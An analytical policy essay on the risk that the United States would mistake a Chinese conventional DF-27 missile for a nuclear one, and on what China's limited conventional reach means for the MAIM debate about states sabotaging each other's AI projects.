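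## How the United States might mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one

American satellites would probably detect a DF-27 within about a minute of launch, and officials would soon know roughly where it was heading. But they would not know whether its warhead was nuclear until it landed. A president who wanted to retaliate before then might have 10 to 15 minutes to decide.

One missile would be unlikely to provoke a nuclear response in that time, because a single warhead cannot disarm the United States and the president would lose little by waiting. The president would find it harder to wait if China launched a salvo. Fighting after either attack could also lead to nuclear use, even if nobody misread the first launch.

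### From launch to impact

The first sign of a launch would be the hot exhaust of a large rocket, which infrared satellites can detect from about 36,000 km above the Earth. The exhaust shows where and when the missile took off, and its brightness and burn time may help analysts identify the type. Once the motors stop, the missile's speed and direction give a first estimate of where it will land. Radars in Alaska can then track the missile and narrow that estimate.

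| Approximate minutes after launch | What officials would learn |
|---|---|
| 1 | A large rocket has left a particular place in China |
| 3 to 4 | The motors have stopped, and there is a first estimate of the impact area |
| 5 to 10 | Radar gives a more accurate track |
| 28 | The warhead lands, and officials learn what it was |

These times are for a ballistic missile flying 8,000 km on the path that needs the least energy, which rises to about 1,260 km. The flight time comes from the standard equations for an orbit around a spherical Earth and ignores air resistance. A missile on a flatter path could arrive sooner. Even then, 8,000 km would take at least 17 minutes, because the Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2021) gives long-range missiles a top speed of about 5 miles (8 km) a second.

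None of these sensors can detect what is inside a warhead. If China used the same type of missile to carry nuclear and conventional warheads of similar size and weight, the exhaust and radar track would look much the same with either. Once the warhead exploded, the United States would know which kind it was, because American satellites also carry detectors for nuclear blasts.

The president would not have the full 28 minutes. Suppose that the alert takes 4 minutes to reach a command centre, officials need 5 more to assess it and brief the president, and crews need another 5 to carry out a launch order:

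28 − 4 − 5 − 5 = 14 minutes

A missile fired from Jilin City would take about 22 minutes to reach Anchorage, 5,500 km away, leaving about 8 minutes for the decision. The three times deducted from the flight time are only illustrative. The first is consistent with the Department of War's report that China's own warning satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

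A glide vehicle would make the track less useful. A radar on the ground cannot detect anything below its horizon, and the greatest distance at which it can detect an object at height *h* is

d = R × arccos(R / (R + h))

where R is the Earth's radius. For a ballistic missile at its peak of 1,260 km, the limit is about 3,700 km. For a glide vehicle at 50 km, it is about 800 km, which the vehicle would cross in roughly three to five minutes. The United States is putting satellites into low orbit to follow such vehicles, but a good track would still not reveal the target, because a glide vehicle can turn.

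The estimated impact area might also cause alarm. Washington State, which is within the DF-27's maximum range, has a base for submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and Montana has nuclear missile silos. For much of its flight, a missile aimed at a data centre in Oregon could look like one aimed at American nuclear forces.

### One missile type, two kinds of warhead

The United States could tell from the type of missile whether the warhead was nuclear only if China used that type for a single kind of warhead. The Congressional Budget Office noted in 2023 that the United States has generally kept separate missile types for nuclear and conventional warheads.

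TWZ says the DF-26 has a "hot swappable" front section, so crews can change the warhead as needed. The Pentagon warned in 2023 that China keeps some nuclear and conventional missiles together in peacetime, and that after a launch "it may not be clear what the PRC launched until it detonates".

The DF-27 may pose the same problem. The Pentagon's 2024 report, which Erickson quotes, left open the possibility of a nuclear payload, so an officer on a warning shift could not rule one out. Even if every DF-27 were conventional, the officer would still have to be sure that the missile was not a nuclear DF-31.

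TWZ suggests that China has deliberately used uncertainty about which of its missiles are nuclear, partly to make up for a small nuclear arsenal. An enemy that cannot tell them apart may hesitate to attack any of them. This helps China before a war, while the missiles are on the ground, but the same uncertainty endangers China once it fires one at the United States.

### The American debate over conventional long-range missiles

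When the United States considered its own conventional long-range missiles, it faced the risk that another country would mistake them for nuclear ones. In 2003 the Pentagon adopted a new mission, "prompt global strike", which meant hitting a target anywhere on Earth within about an hour without relying on nearby bases. Planners had in mind the attacks on al-Qaeda in Afghanistan in 2001, when American forces had no bases in the region and the targets could move or hide.

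The Air Force worked on a glide vehicle that a long-range missile would carry. The Navy proposed a quicker option, which was to replace the nuclear warheads on a small number of its submarines' Trident missiles with conventional ones.

In 2004 Congress gave the Air Force $21.6 million for its glide vehicle, more than the $16.4 million the service had requested, but barred any work on arming it or launching it from a long-range nuclear missile. Lawmakers would reconsider once there were international safeguards against mistaking a conventional missile for a nuclear one.

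The Navy then requested $127 million in 2007 funding for the conventional Trident. Both armed services committees objected that countries such as Russia might mistake a launch for a nuclear attack. Congress refused to fund the conversion but allowed some general research and paid the National Academy of Sciences $5 million to study the problem. The next year the Navy requested $175 million. Congress again declined and instead put $100 million into a shared fund for all prompt-strike research. The Senate committee wanted any resulting weapon to be "clearly and unambiguously non-nuclear".

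The academy's 2008 study considered the risk of misreading a launch less serious than Congress did. It noted that the United States and Russia had tracked hundreds of each other's launches and could work out where a missile was going. It concluded that the risk was not a reason to give up the programme. But it found that glide vehicles would increase the risk, because their targets are harder to predict, and that a new conventional-only missile might not remove it.

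The Pentagon eventually moved to a shorter-range weapon. From 2012 it considered a glide vehicle on an intermediate-range missile, which the Navy would fire from submarines that carry no nuclear missiles. In an October 2017 test, a glide vehicle flew more than 2,000 nautical miles (3,700 km) from Hawaii to the Marshall Islands.

The comparison with China is imperfect because Congress mainly feared that Russia would misread a U.S. missile passing over or near it on the way to another target. U.S. officers tracking a DF-27 fired at Oregon would be right that their country was under attack, and could be wrong only about whether its warhead was nuclear.

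### Would the American remedies work for China?

In a 2004 report to Congress, the Air Force proposed several ways to reduce the risk, and the Congressional Research Service examined the weaknesses of each. All of these measures would be harder for China to use.

The U.S. Air Force offered to keep conventional missiles at a base such as Vandenberg in California, which had no equipment for handling nuclear warheads. Separating the missiles this way works only if the other side can observe the separation and believes it. China would probably have to move its DF-27 launchers away from their home bases to put the northwestern states within range, and the move would take them into a region that already has a brigade with nuclear DF-31AGs.

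Another proposal was to distinguish conventional missiles by their flight path. The Air Force planned to keep its missile below 500,000 feet (about 150 km), far lower than a nuclear missile normally flies. A DF-27 with a glide vehicle might follow a similarly unusual path. But the Pentagon thinks China is probably also developing a glide vehicle for nuclear attacks on distant targets, so a low path would not prove that the warhead was conventional.

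The United States could also have told Russia before a launch, or used a special hotline just afterwards. For China, either step would mean warning the country it was about to hit. A call before launch would give the Americans time to prepare, though a call a few minutes afterwards would do China much less harm. American officials might not believe that the missile was conventional, since a government making a nuclear attack would have every reason to say the same thing. Or China might not call at all. In late 2024 the PLA ignored a request from America's most senior military officer for a call.

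Inspections can confirm that missiles have no nuclear warheads only on the day of the visit, because crews can change the warheads afterward. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, therefore counted conventional warheads on long-range ballistic missiles as if they were nuclear. American officials explained that telling the two apart would be nearly impossible. China was never a party to the treaty, which expired in February 2026.

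A government could combine these measures, and they would probably help in a slow crisis. The Congressional Research Service doubts they would be enough in a sudden one, when officials have little time and incomplete information.

### One missile or a salvo

Some analysts think a conventional missile would let China strike the United States with much less risk of nuclear retaliation. American supporters of prompt conventional strike similarly argued that a president without such a weapon might have to choose between using a nuclear missile and doing nothing. Critics replied that the president had always had other conventional forces, even if they took hours or days to arrive. That argument is weaker for China, which has few other conventional ways to hit the 48 contiguous states.

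Other analysts think the uncertainty makes any launch at the American homeland dangerous for China. TWZ warns that the United States might retaliate before the warhead arrived, and that China might be more willing to attack if its leaders believed they could escape a nuclear response.

If China launched a single missile, the United States would have stronger reasons to wait for it to land than to retaliate early. It has about 400 nuclear missiles in silos and more on submarines at sea, and one warhead could destroy only a tiny fraction of them. Retaliating early would not stop the incoming warhead. By waiting, the president would prevent a nuclear war if the warhead was conventional and could still respond if it was nuclear.

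A single missile might well miss, but the more missiles China fired to be sure of a hit, the more the attack would resemble a nuclear one.

If China fired 12 missiles at the continental United States, American officials would have to consider whether this was the start of a larger attack, or an attempt to destroy the radars and command posts they would need to respond to one. A president who expected to lose those might feel pressure to act before the missiles landed. China might also attack American satellites at the same time. The Department of War expects China to use jammers, lasers and other anti-satellite weapons in a war, and officials who had just lost a warning satellite would be more likely to fear that the missiles were nuclear.

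The small number of missiles would be another reason to wait. A serious attempt to disarm the United States would need hundreds of missiles, and China has just over 300 land-based nuclear launchers that are probably loaded. Twelve missiles from one part of China would look very different from such an attempt. The president would probably still wait, but with a smaller margin for error than with a single missile.

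Accurate conventional warheads could cause nuclear escalation even if everyone knew they were conventional. Russian officials used to complain that enough American ones could threaten Russia's nuclear forces without a nuclear explosion. A dozen DF-27s could not threaten American nuclear forces in this way, but they might damage a warning radar.

Nuclear use is more likely to result from the American response to a conventional strike than from the United States mistaking the missile for a nuclear one. The United States would want to destroy the remaining DF-27 launchers and might hit nuclear missiles kept nearby. China would then have to decide whether the Americans were trying to eliminate its nuclear force.

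China could also mistake an incoming American conventional missile for a nuclear one. In 2008 the National Academy of Sciences thought that only Russia could make this mistake, because no other nuclear power could detect and track American launches. China now has infrared satellites and large radars that can do this. The Department of War believes China is learning to launch its nuclear missiles on warning, before an enemy's missiles arrive. If so, Chinese leaders, like the American president, would have to judge whether a missile was nuclear before it landed, but with a newer warning system and a smaller nuclear force at risk.

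Firing a conventional missile at the continental United States carries a large risk for China compared with attacking a base in Guam or not attacking at all, which may be the alternatives that matter to Beijing. It is surely still safer than firing a nuclear missile.

### What each government says about nuclear use

China's State Council Information Office restated in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) that China would not be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". If Washington trusted this pledge completely, it could assume that any Chinese missile arriving before an American nuclear attack was conventional.

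American officials do not fully trust China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The Department of War thinks Beijing increasingly wants its nuclear weapons to discourage other countries from joining even a conventional war, which is hard to reconcile with that pledge. Xiaodon Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, notes that China's white paper neither acknowledges nor explains the country's nuclear build-up. The white paper mentions improvements in early warning and "rapid response" but does not confirm the American claim about firing on warning.

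The pledge would also be of little help to a warning officer. It may be sincere, and it makes a Chinese nuclear attack less likely, but if China broke it, the Americans would probably find out only when the warhead exploded.

The United States has made no such promise. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, it declared that it might use nuclear weapons in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" such as those on civilian infrastructure or on nuclear command and warning systems. The Biden administration's 2022 review narrowed the language to a small range of attacks with very serious, strategic-level consequences.

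The second Trump administration has kept this policy. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators there would be no new formal review and praised the policy of Trump's first term, according to Xiaodon Liang's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (2026). In August, Colby and the head of US Strategic Command confirmed that the declared policy would not change.

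A data centre is civilian infrastructure, so an attack on one could count as a "significant non-nuclear strategic attack", for which the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response. But the president would decide whether the attack was "significant". Destroying one building with few deaths would be a weak reason to start a nuclear war, so a threat to do so might not be believable. The threat would be more credible if the attack killed many people or damaged a warning radar. The vagueness is intentional, since China would know from a clear line how much it could destroy safely.

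The United States may also gain more ways to respond. Xiaodon Liang reports in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) that a Pentagon strategy review will recommend more options for limited nuclear use, probably with smaller, shorter-range weapons. Colby wants options that a president could rationally choose, and the head of Strategic Command says they would make an adversary less likely to use nuclear weapons. They might also make it easier to consider a nuclear response to a conventional attack, though neither official described that as their purpose.

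### Launch notices and talks in 2026

China and the United States have no regular arrangement for telling each other about missile tests. China has one with Russia that covers some launches. It gave notice of its September 2024 test to the United States, France, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, but not to Japan or the Philippines. American officials welcomed the notice and asked China to make the practice routine or to join the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement under which countries announce launches in advance, but China did neither.

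China's submarine missile test of 6 July 2026 turned advance notice into an open dispute. AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026) reports that a State Department official complained two days later that China had given only a few hours' notice and too little detail. At a disarmament meeting in Geneva in August, another American official said that China had given two hours' notice at best and had not told every country affected. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026) reports that 41 countries, including the United States, signed a statement committing to give advance notice.

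China's representative, Li Chijiang, replied that China had acted responsibly. CGTN's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026) reports his argument that Washington was criticising a goodwill gesture and citing a code that is only voluntary. Both accounts can be true, because China gave notice that it had no legal duty to give, but two hours leaves little time to warn ships and aircraft or to pass the message through a large military.

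Advance notice of missile tests would reduce false alarms in peacetime. It would not directly help in a war, when neither side would announce its attacks, but the habit of exchanging messages might make a wartime call slightly more believable. A full-range DF-27 test, announced in advance, would also give American analysts a good record of what that missile looks like in flight.

Wider talks have only just restarted. China suspended arms control consultations with the United States in April 2024, and the Pentagon reported at the end of 2025 that China had "no appetite" for more. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. In their declaration, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but made no new arms control agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026). Trump said afterwards that a deal to limit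 nuclear weapons would be hard to reach.

Part of the difficulty, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), is that Beijing has less reason to accept limits because China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. That objection does not apply to launch notices because they would not require China to give up any missiles.

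## What the gap in reach means for threats against AI projects

China could probably delay an American AI project without using nuclear weapons, but it probably could not stop one. Its conventional missiles cannot reach the largest American data centres from Chinese soil. China would have to rely on cyberattack, sabotage and theft, or fire missiles at chip plants, data centres and bases outside the United States. A nuclear attack could destroy enough American computing to end a project, but Washington might not believe that Beijing would start a nuclear war over one.

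China's limited ability to strike the continental United States with conventional weapons matters for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that rivals deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Because the United States leads in AI, the Chinese threat against American projects is more important today than the American threat against Chinese ones.

### The MAIM argument, premise by premise

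Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three premises and gives a rough probability for each, assuming the earlier ones hold. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The last column below, which is not in Delaney's paper, shows where the argument depends on China's ability to strike.

| Premise | Probability | What China would need |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | Good intelligence, but no weapons |
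| China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months | 60% | A way to reach and damage American projects |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | A believable threat of worse to come |

Multiplying the three gives the chance that MAIM works as a description of what will happen:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

These numbers already account for some of China's weakness. In an endnote, Delaney doubts that China could launch a long-range missile that Americans would know was not nuclear. The note names the DF-41 and DF-5B but not the DF-27, which would have the same problem. The 60% for the second premise must therefore rest largely on cyberattack and sabotage. A reader who thinks those would seldom set the United States back six months might give that premise 30%, which would lower the total to about 13%.

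The first premise is also in dispute. Mazarr reports in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American think tank RAND, that Chinese experts do not see a moment of great strategic disadvantage approaching. Most of them expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to this kind of doubt in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to the danger as American ones. Hendrycks is one of MAIM's three original authors. None of these writers cites an official Chinese document that names American AI sites as targets, so China's interest in attacking those sites is inferred from what it could lose.

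### Does MAIM need both sides to have missiles?

Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a stable standoff requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's AI projects and enough ability to sabotage them. The sabotage does not have to involve a missile. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to advanced AI development.

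"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, predicts that cyberattacks and covert sabotage would come before missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. They also stress that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not require a force that could survive a first strike and retaliate, because a state disrupts a rival's project before it is finished.

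This is a good answer to the claim that unequal missile ranges refute MAIM, but it leaves a problem with escalation. A cyberattack puts more pressure on a government that fears what may come next. Delaney similarly argues that China could show it was serious by moving gradually from mild attacks to severe ones. But China has few options between sabotage and nuclear weapons, at least inside the 48 states. If American leaders know this, they may put up with the cyberattacks and continue their AI projects. The United States, by contrast, could follow a cyberattack on a Chinese data centre with a conventional strike.

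Hendrycks and Khoja write about states in general and do not ask which states could hit a rival's data centres. Mazarr considers this question for the United States and China and finds that neither could credibly threaten such strikes, because neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

Whether an attacker needs to hit hundreds of targets depends on its aim. By Epoch AI's figures, destroying the five largest American sites would remove only about an eighth of the world's AI computing, which supports Mazarr's argument if the aim is to stop American AI altogether. An attacker that wanted to delay one company's training run might need to disable only one or two campuses. The United States could plausibly do that in China with conventional weapons, but China could do it in the United States only if the campuses were in the Northwest or a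 submarine got close enough.

### Delay or denial

Critics of MAIM mostly object that sabotage would not stop a determined rival, and this objection would hold even if both sides had plenty of missiles. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) distinguishes deterrence by denial, where the rival expects its project to fail, from deterrence by punishment, where it expects the project to succeed but the consequences to outweigh the benefits. The essay argues that sabotage offers only weak denial. Developers can restore the last good copy of a model, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. A delay may not deter a government that thinks it is close to permanent dominance, so the attacker would have to threaten punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

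Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a company can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. A threatened country also gains little by giving in. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a country that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, since it loses the programme either way.

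Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be useful without stopping the project. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and if it kept hardening its sites while refusing to talk, it would reveal its intentions. The first benefit is smaller against the United States, because distance already protects most American campuses from Chinese conventional missiles at no cost. American companies still have to guard against hackers and saboteurs, but they have other reasons to do so.

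If an attack delays an American AI project by only a few weeks, its timing matters a great deal, and China would have to know when the project was about to become dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals cannot observe each other's progress well enough to know this. Hendrycks and Khoja propose watching for AI systems that do AI research without human help, which they expect would take months or years to produce superintelligence. MIRI answers that such systems might produce it too quickly for anyone to respond. Because China's means of attack are mostly temporary in effect, it would have less room to strike too early than a state that could destroy a rival's computing outright.

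### The case for striking first

Before MAIM appeared, Katzke and Futerman (2024) explained in *The Manhattan Trap* why a state falling behind might attack. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman work out what would follow from these assumptions without defending them.

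On those assumptions, an American project would threaten China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, which now protects it from attack. China would have to act before the project succeeded, because afterwards it could no longer resist. A full nuclear attack would be suicidal, but Beijing might judge that it could keep a limited attack from growing into a general war. The two authors mention cyberattack, conventional weapons and small nuclear weapons as possible means. They think having a non-nuclear option might make an attack more likely, since the attacker would fear full-scale retaliation less.

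China's short reach makes a conventional first strike less tempting. They argue that an attacker must expect to destroy enough infrastructure to remove the American lead. A few DF-27s that can reach only Oregon and its neighbours could not do that. But the motive would remain, and a frightened Chinese government might turn to cyberattack or even nuclear weapons. A conventional missile that could reach Texas and Indiana would give it an option less drastic than nuclear war, which might also make it more willing to attack.

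Katzke and Futerman say a race might avoid this danger if the rival doesn't understand what superintelligence means, if the leader keeps its project secret, or if the rival thinks it has a good enough chance of winning. They think so large a project is unlikely to stay secret. The last possibility is more plausible, particularly if China can steal American models and keep up. Tight security therefore protects Washington's lead but also gives China more reason to attack.

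They conclude that both countries would do better to hold back together, and illustrate this with a simple game. Each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when

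10*p* > 1 + *p*, or *p* > 1/9

With these payoffs, a state needs to believe only that there is a better than one in nine chance that the other will show restraint. The numbers are illustrative, and a government that valued winning more highly would need much more trust.

War games give mixed hints about what leaders would do. Katzke and Futerman cite one in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. MIRI describes exercises in which the United States and China kept sabotaging each other, and both continued to make progress, but more slowly. These games may show how people reason under pressure, but they are poor evidence of what real weapons would do, because the organisers decide the weapons' effects in advance.

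### What China could use instead

The table gives a judgement for each alternative to a conventional strike on the 48 states. An alternative is marked "Discussed" if at least one writer in the MAIM debate or on the first-strike problem treats it as a way to interfere with AI.

| Option | Likely effect on a leading American project | Link to AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Delay, probably days to weeks each time | Discussed |
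| Covert sabotage | Delay, perhaps months at one site | Discussed |
| Stealing the model | No delay, but a smaller American lead | Discussed |
| Missiles at Asian chip plants | Delay to later projects, little effect on one already running | Plants discussed as targets; use of China's regional missiles inferred |
| Missiles at Gulf AI sites | Mostly punishment | Iran has attacked data centres there; Chinese attack inferred |
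| Missiles at American bases in Asia | Punishment only | Inferred |
| Nuclear attack | Could stop it | Discussed |

#### Cyberattack, sabotage and theft

The Pentagon judges that Chinese cyberattacks could disrupt a natural gas pipeline in the United States for days to weeks. It also says in its 2025 report that a Chinese hacking campaign called Volt Typhoon had infiltrated critical American infrastructure, which could let China act quickly in a war. Both judgements concern infrastructure in general, so applying them to AI sites is an inference.

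An interruption of that length would be expensive for an AI company but would not end its project. If each attack delayed a project by three weeks, China would need about nine attacks to cause the six-month delay in Delaney's second premise, and the defenders would learn from each one. Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage would work, since each side might use up its methods as the other improved its defences. An attack that destroyed chips would delay a project longer than one that only cut the power, but MIRI expects operators to notice and switch off their machines before the damage spreads far.

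China might also hesitate to attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States has left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer the complaint that MAIM has no precise red lines by pointing out that no rival has taken down the American power grid, even though nobody knows exactly what would provoke retaliation. Their example also weakens their argument, because it suggests that vague American threats already deter the kind of attack that China is expected to make under MAIM.

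Covert sabotage on American soil could do more lasting damage than hacking. Delaney lists it after cyberattack and before the assassination of AI researchers, which is followed by conventional missiles. China could deny responsibility, and distance would not matter if it hired people already in the United States. But damaging one site would not stop a company with several, and a campaign against many sites would be hard to hide.

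Theft may suit China best. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM argues that stealing a model is a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft would leave the American project running but give China less reason to fear it. China would still need enough chips to make good use of the stolen model, and the United States has more of them.

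#### Chip plants in Taiwan and South Korea

China's regional missiles can easily reach the plants that make most of the world's advanced AI chips and much of the memory those chips use. The table gives great-circle distances, rounded to the nearest 10 km for the Asian plants and the nearest 100 km for the Gulf site.

| Place | What is there | Chinese starting point | Distance (km) | Missiles with enough range |
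|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu, Taiwan | TSMC chip plants | Fuzhou | 220 | Short-range ballistic missiles |
| Tainan, Taiwan | TSMC chip plants | Xiamen | 270 | Short-range ballistic missiles |
| Pyeongtaek, South Korea | Samsung memory chip plants | Eastern tip of Shandong | 390 | Short-range ballistic missiles |
| Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE | Kashgar | 2,600 | DF-26 |

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most advanced AI chips. The Rocket Force has enough short-range missiles to fire them in large numbers, but probably not enough DF-27s to do the same. Katzke and Futerman list both chip plants and data centres as possible targets of an attack meant to stop a superintelligence project, and Barnett and Scher say a state might destroy chip supply chains.

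Chips already in Texas or Indiana would keep working if the chip plants in Taiwan were lost, so a training run under way could continue, but the next project would suffer. If the largest site's power keeps doubling every ten months and that growth depends on new chips, a year without new chips would leave the site with less than half the power it would otherwise have had. The delay could last years because modern chip plants take that long to build. TSMC also makes chips near Phoenix, outside the DF-27's published range, but a plant there could not soon replace its factories in Taiwan.

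China would lose a lot by causing this delay. Firing missiles at Taiwan would start the war that China's forces have spent decades preparing for, and would wreck factories that Beijing would presumably like to control. Attacking South Korea would mean attacking an American treaty ally. If China were already at war over Taiwan, it would lose less by hitting the plants, but slowing American AI might then be a side benefit of the war rather than the reason for it.

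#### AI sites in the Gulf

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) take Iran's March 2026 strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites as a sign that data centres become strategic targets once AI contributes to national power. About a month later, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia among the companies it considered legitimate targets. It then threatened the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the United Arab Emirates but did not carry out that threat.

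China could reach Abu Dhabi with a DF-26. Even from Korla, about 900 km deeper inside China than Kashgar, Abu Dhabi is roughly 3,500 km away, which is within the missile's range. The missile would have to fly over several countries, including Afghanistan and Iran. Amazon's experience suggests that a successful strike could put a Gulf campus out of use for months.

A Chinese strike on a Gulf site would stop an American AI project only if the company depended on that site and could not move the work. The largest American campuses are in the United States, so the attack would mostly hurt the site's owners and the host country. China would also be bombing a state that is not its rival, with much less reason than Iran had in the middle of a regional war.

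#### American bases in Asia

Chinese strikes on Okinawa or Guam could kill many Americans and destroy expensive aircraft, but they would not damage the computers training an AI model. MIRI considers attacks on assets unrelated to AI as a way to force a rival to open its projects to inspection, though it does not mention bases in Asia. It says the idea appears to be unprecedented and needs more research.

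A Chinese threat to strike American bases as punishment for an AI project is believable in one respect, because China clearly could carry it out. But a strike would probably start a major war, which would give the American government more reason to speed up military AI. Beijing could therefore gain more from threatening the bases than from hitting them, and the threat would work only if Washington cared more about avoiding that war than about finishing the project.

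#### Nuclear threats

China's nuclear missiles can reach every large American AI site. Delaney lists small nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure as one option and nuclear explosions high above the United States as the most extreme. The electromagnetic pulse from a few such explosions could damage electronics across the country and set AI development back by years. A nuclear attack is the Chinese option most likely to stop American AI, but it would break Beijing's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, damage much more than computers, and invite nuclear retaliation.

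Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. That preference seems likely while domination is only a forecast. If Chinese leaders became certain that an American system was about to disarm them, Katzke and Futerman's reasoning would be stronger.

China's nuclear weapons also give Washington a reason to limit its response to a cyberattack or an act of sabotage, even if China doesn't directly threaten to use them. This makes those milder attacks somewhat safer for China.

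### Would either side want to close the gap?

MAIM's defenders want AI projects to remain vulnerable to rivals. Barnett and Scher note that countries could deliberately increase this vulnerability, and ask what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would be. It is hard to imagine an American government agreeing to make its data centers easier for China to attack. Agreed inspections seem more realistic because they would give China information but no new way to attack.

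Other writers propose making attacks less useful. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while spreading out, hiding and hardening their own systems. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making American AI more resilient. Such measures would protect against hackers and saboteurs now and longer-range missiles later. But they might also alarm China, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that racing in secret with heavily hardened systems would invite panic.

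The imbalance may not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that any deterrence based on sabotage is likely to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will change what a project needs. If companies could train leading models with much less computing, they could spread the work over more and smaller sites, which would make missiles less of a threat. If projects stayed concentrated in a few giant campuses, a longer-range conventional missile would give China much of the ability it now lacks to threaten them physically.
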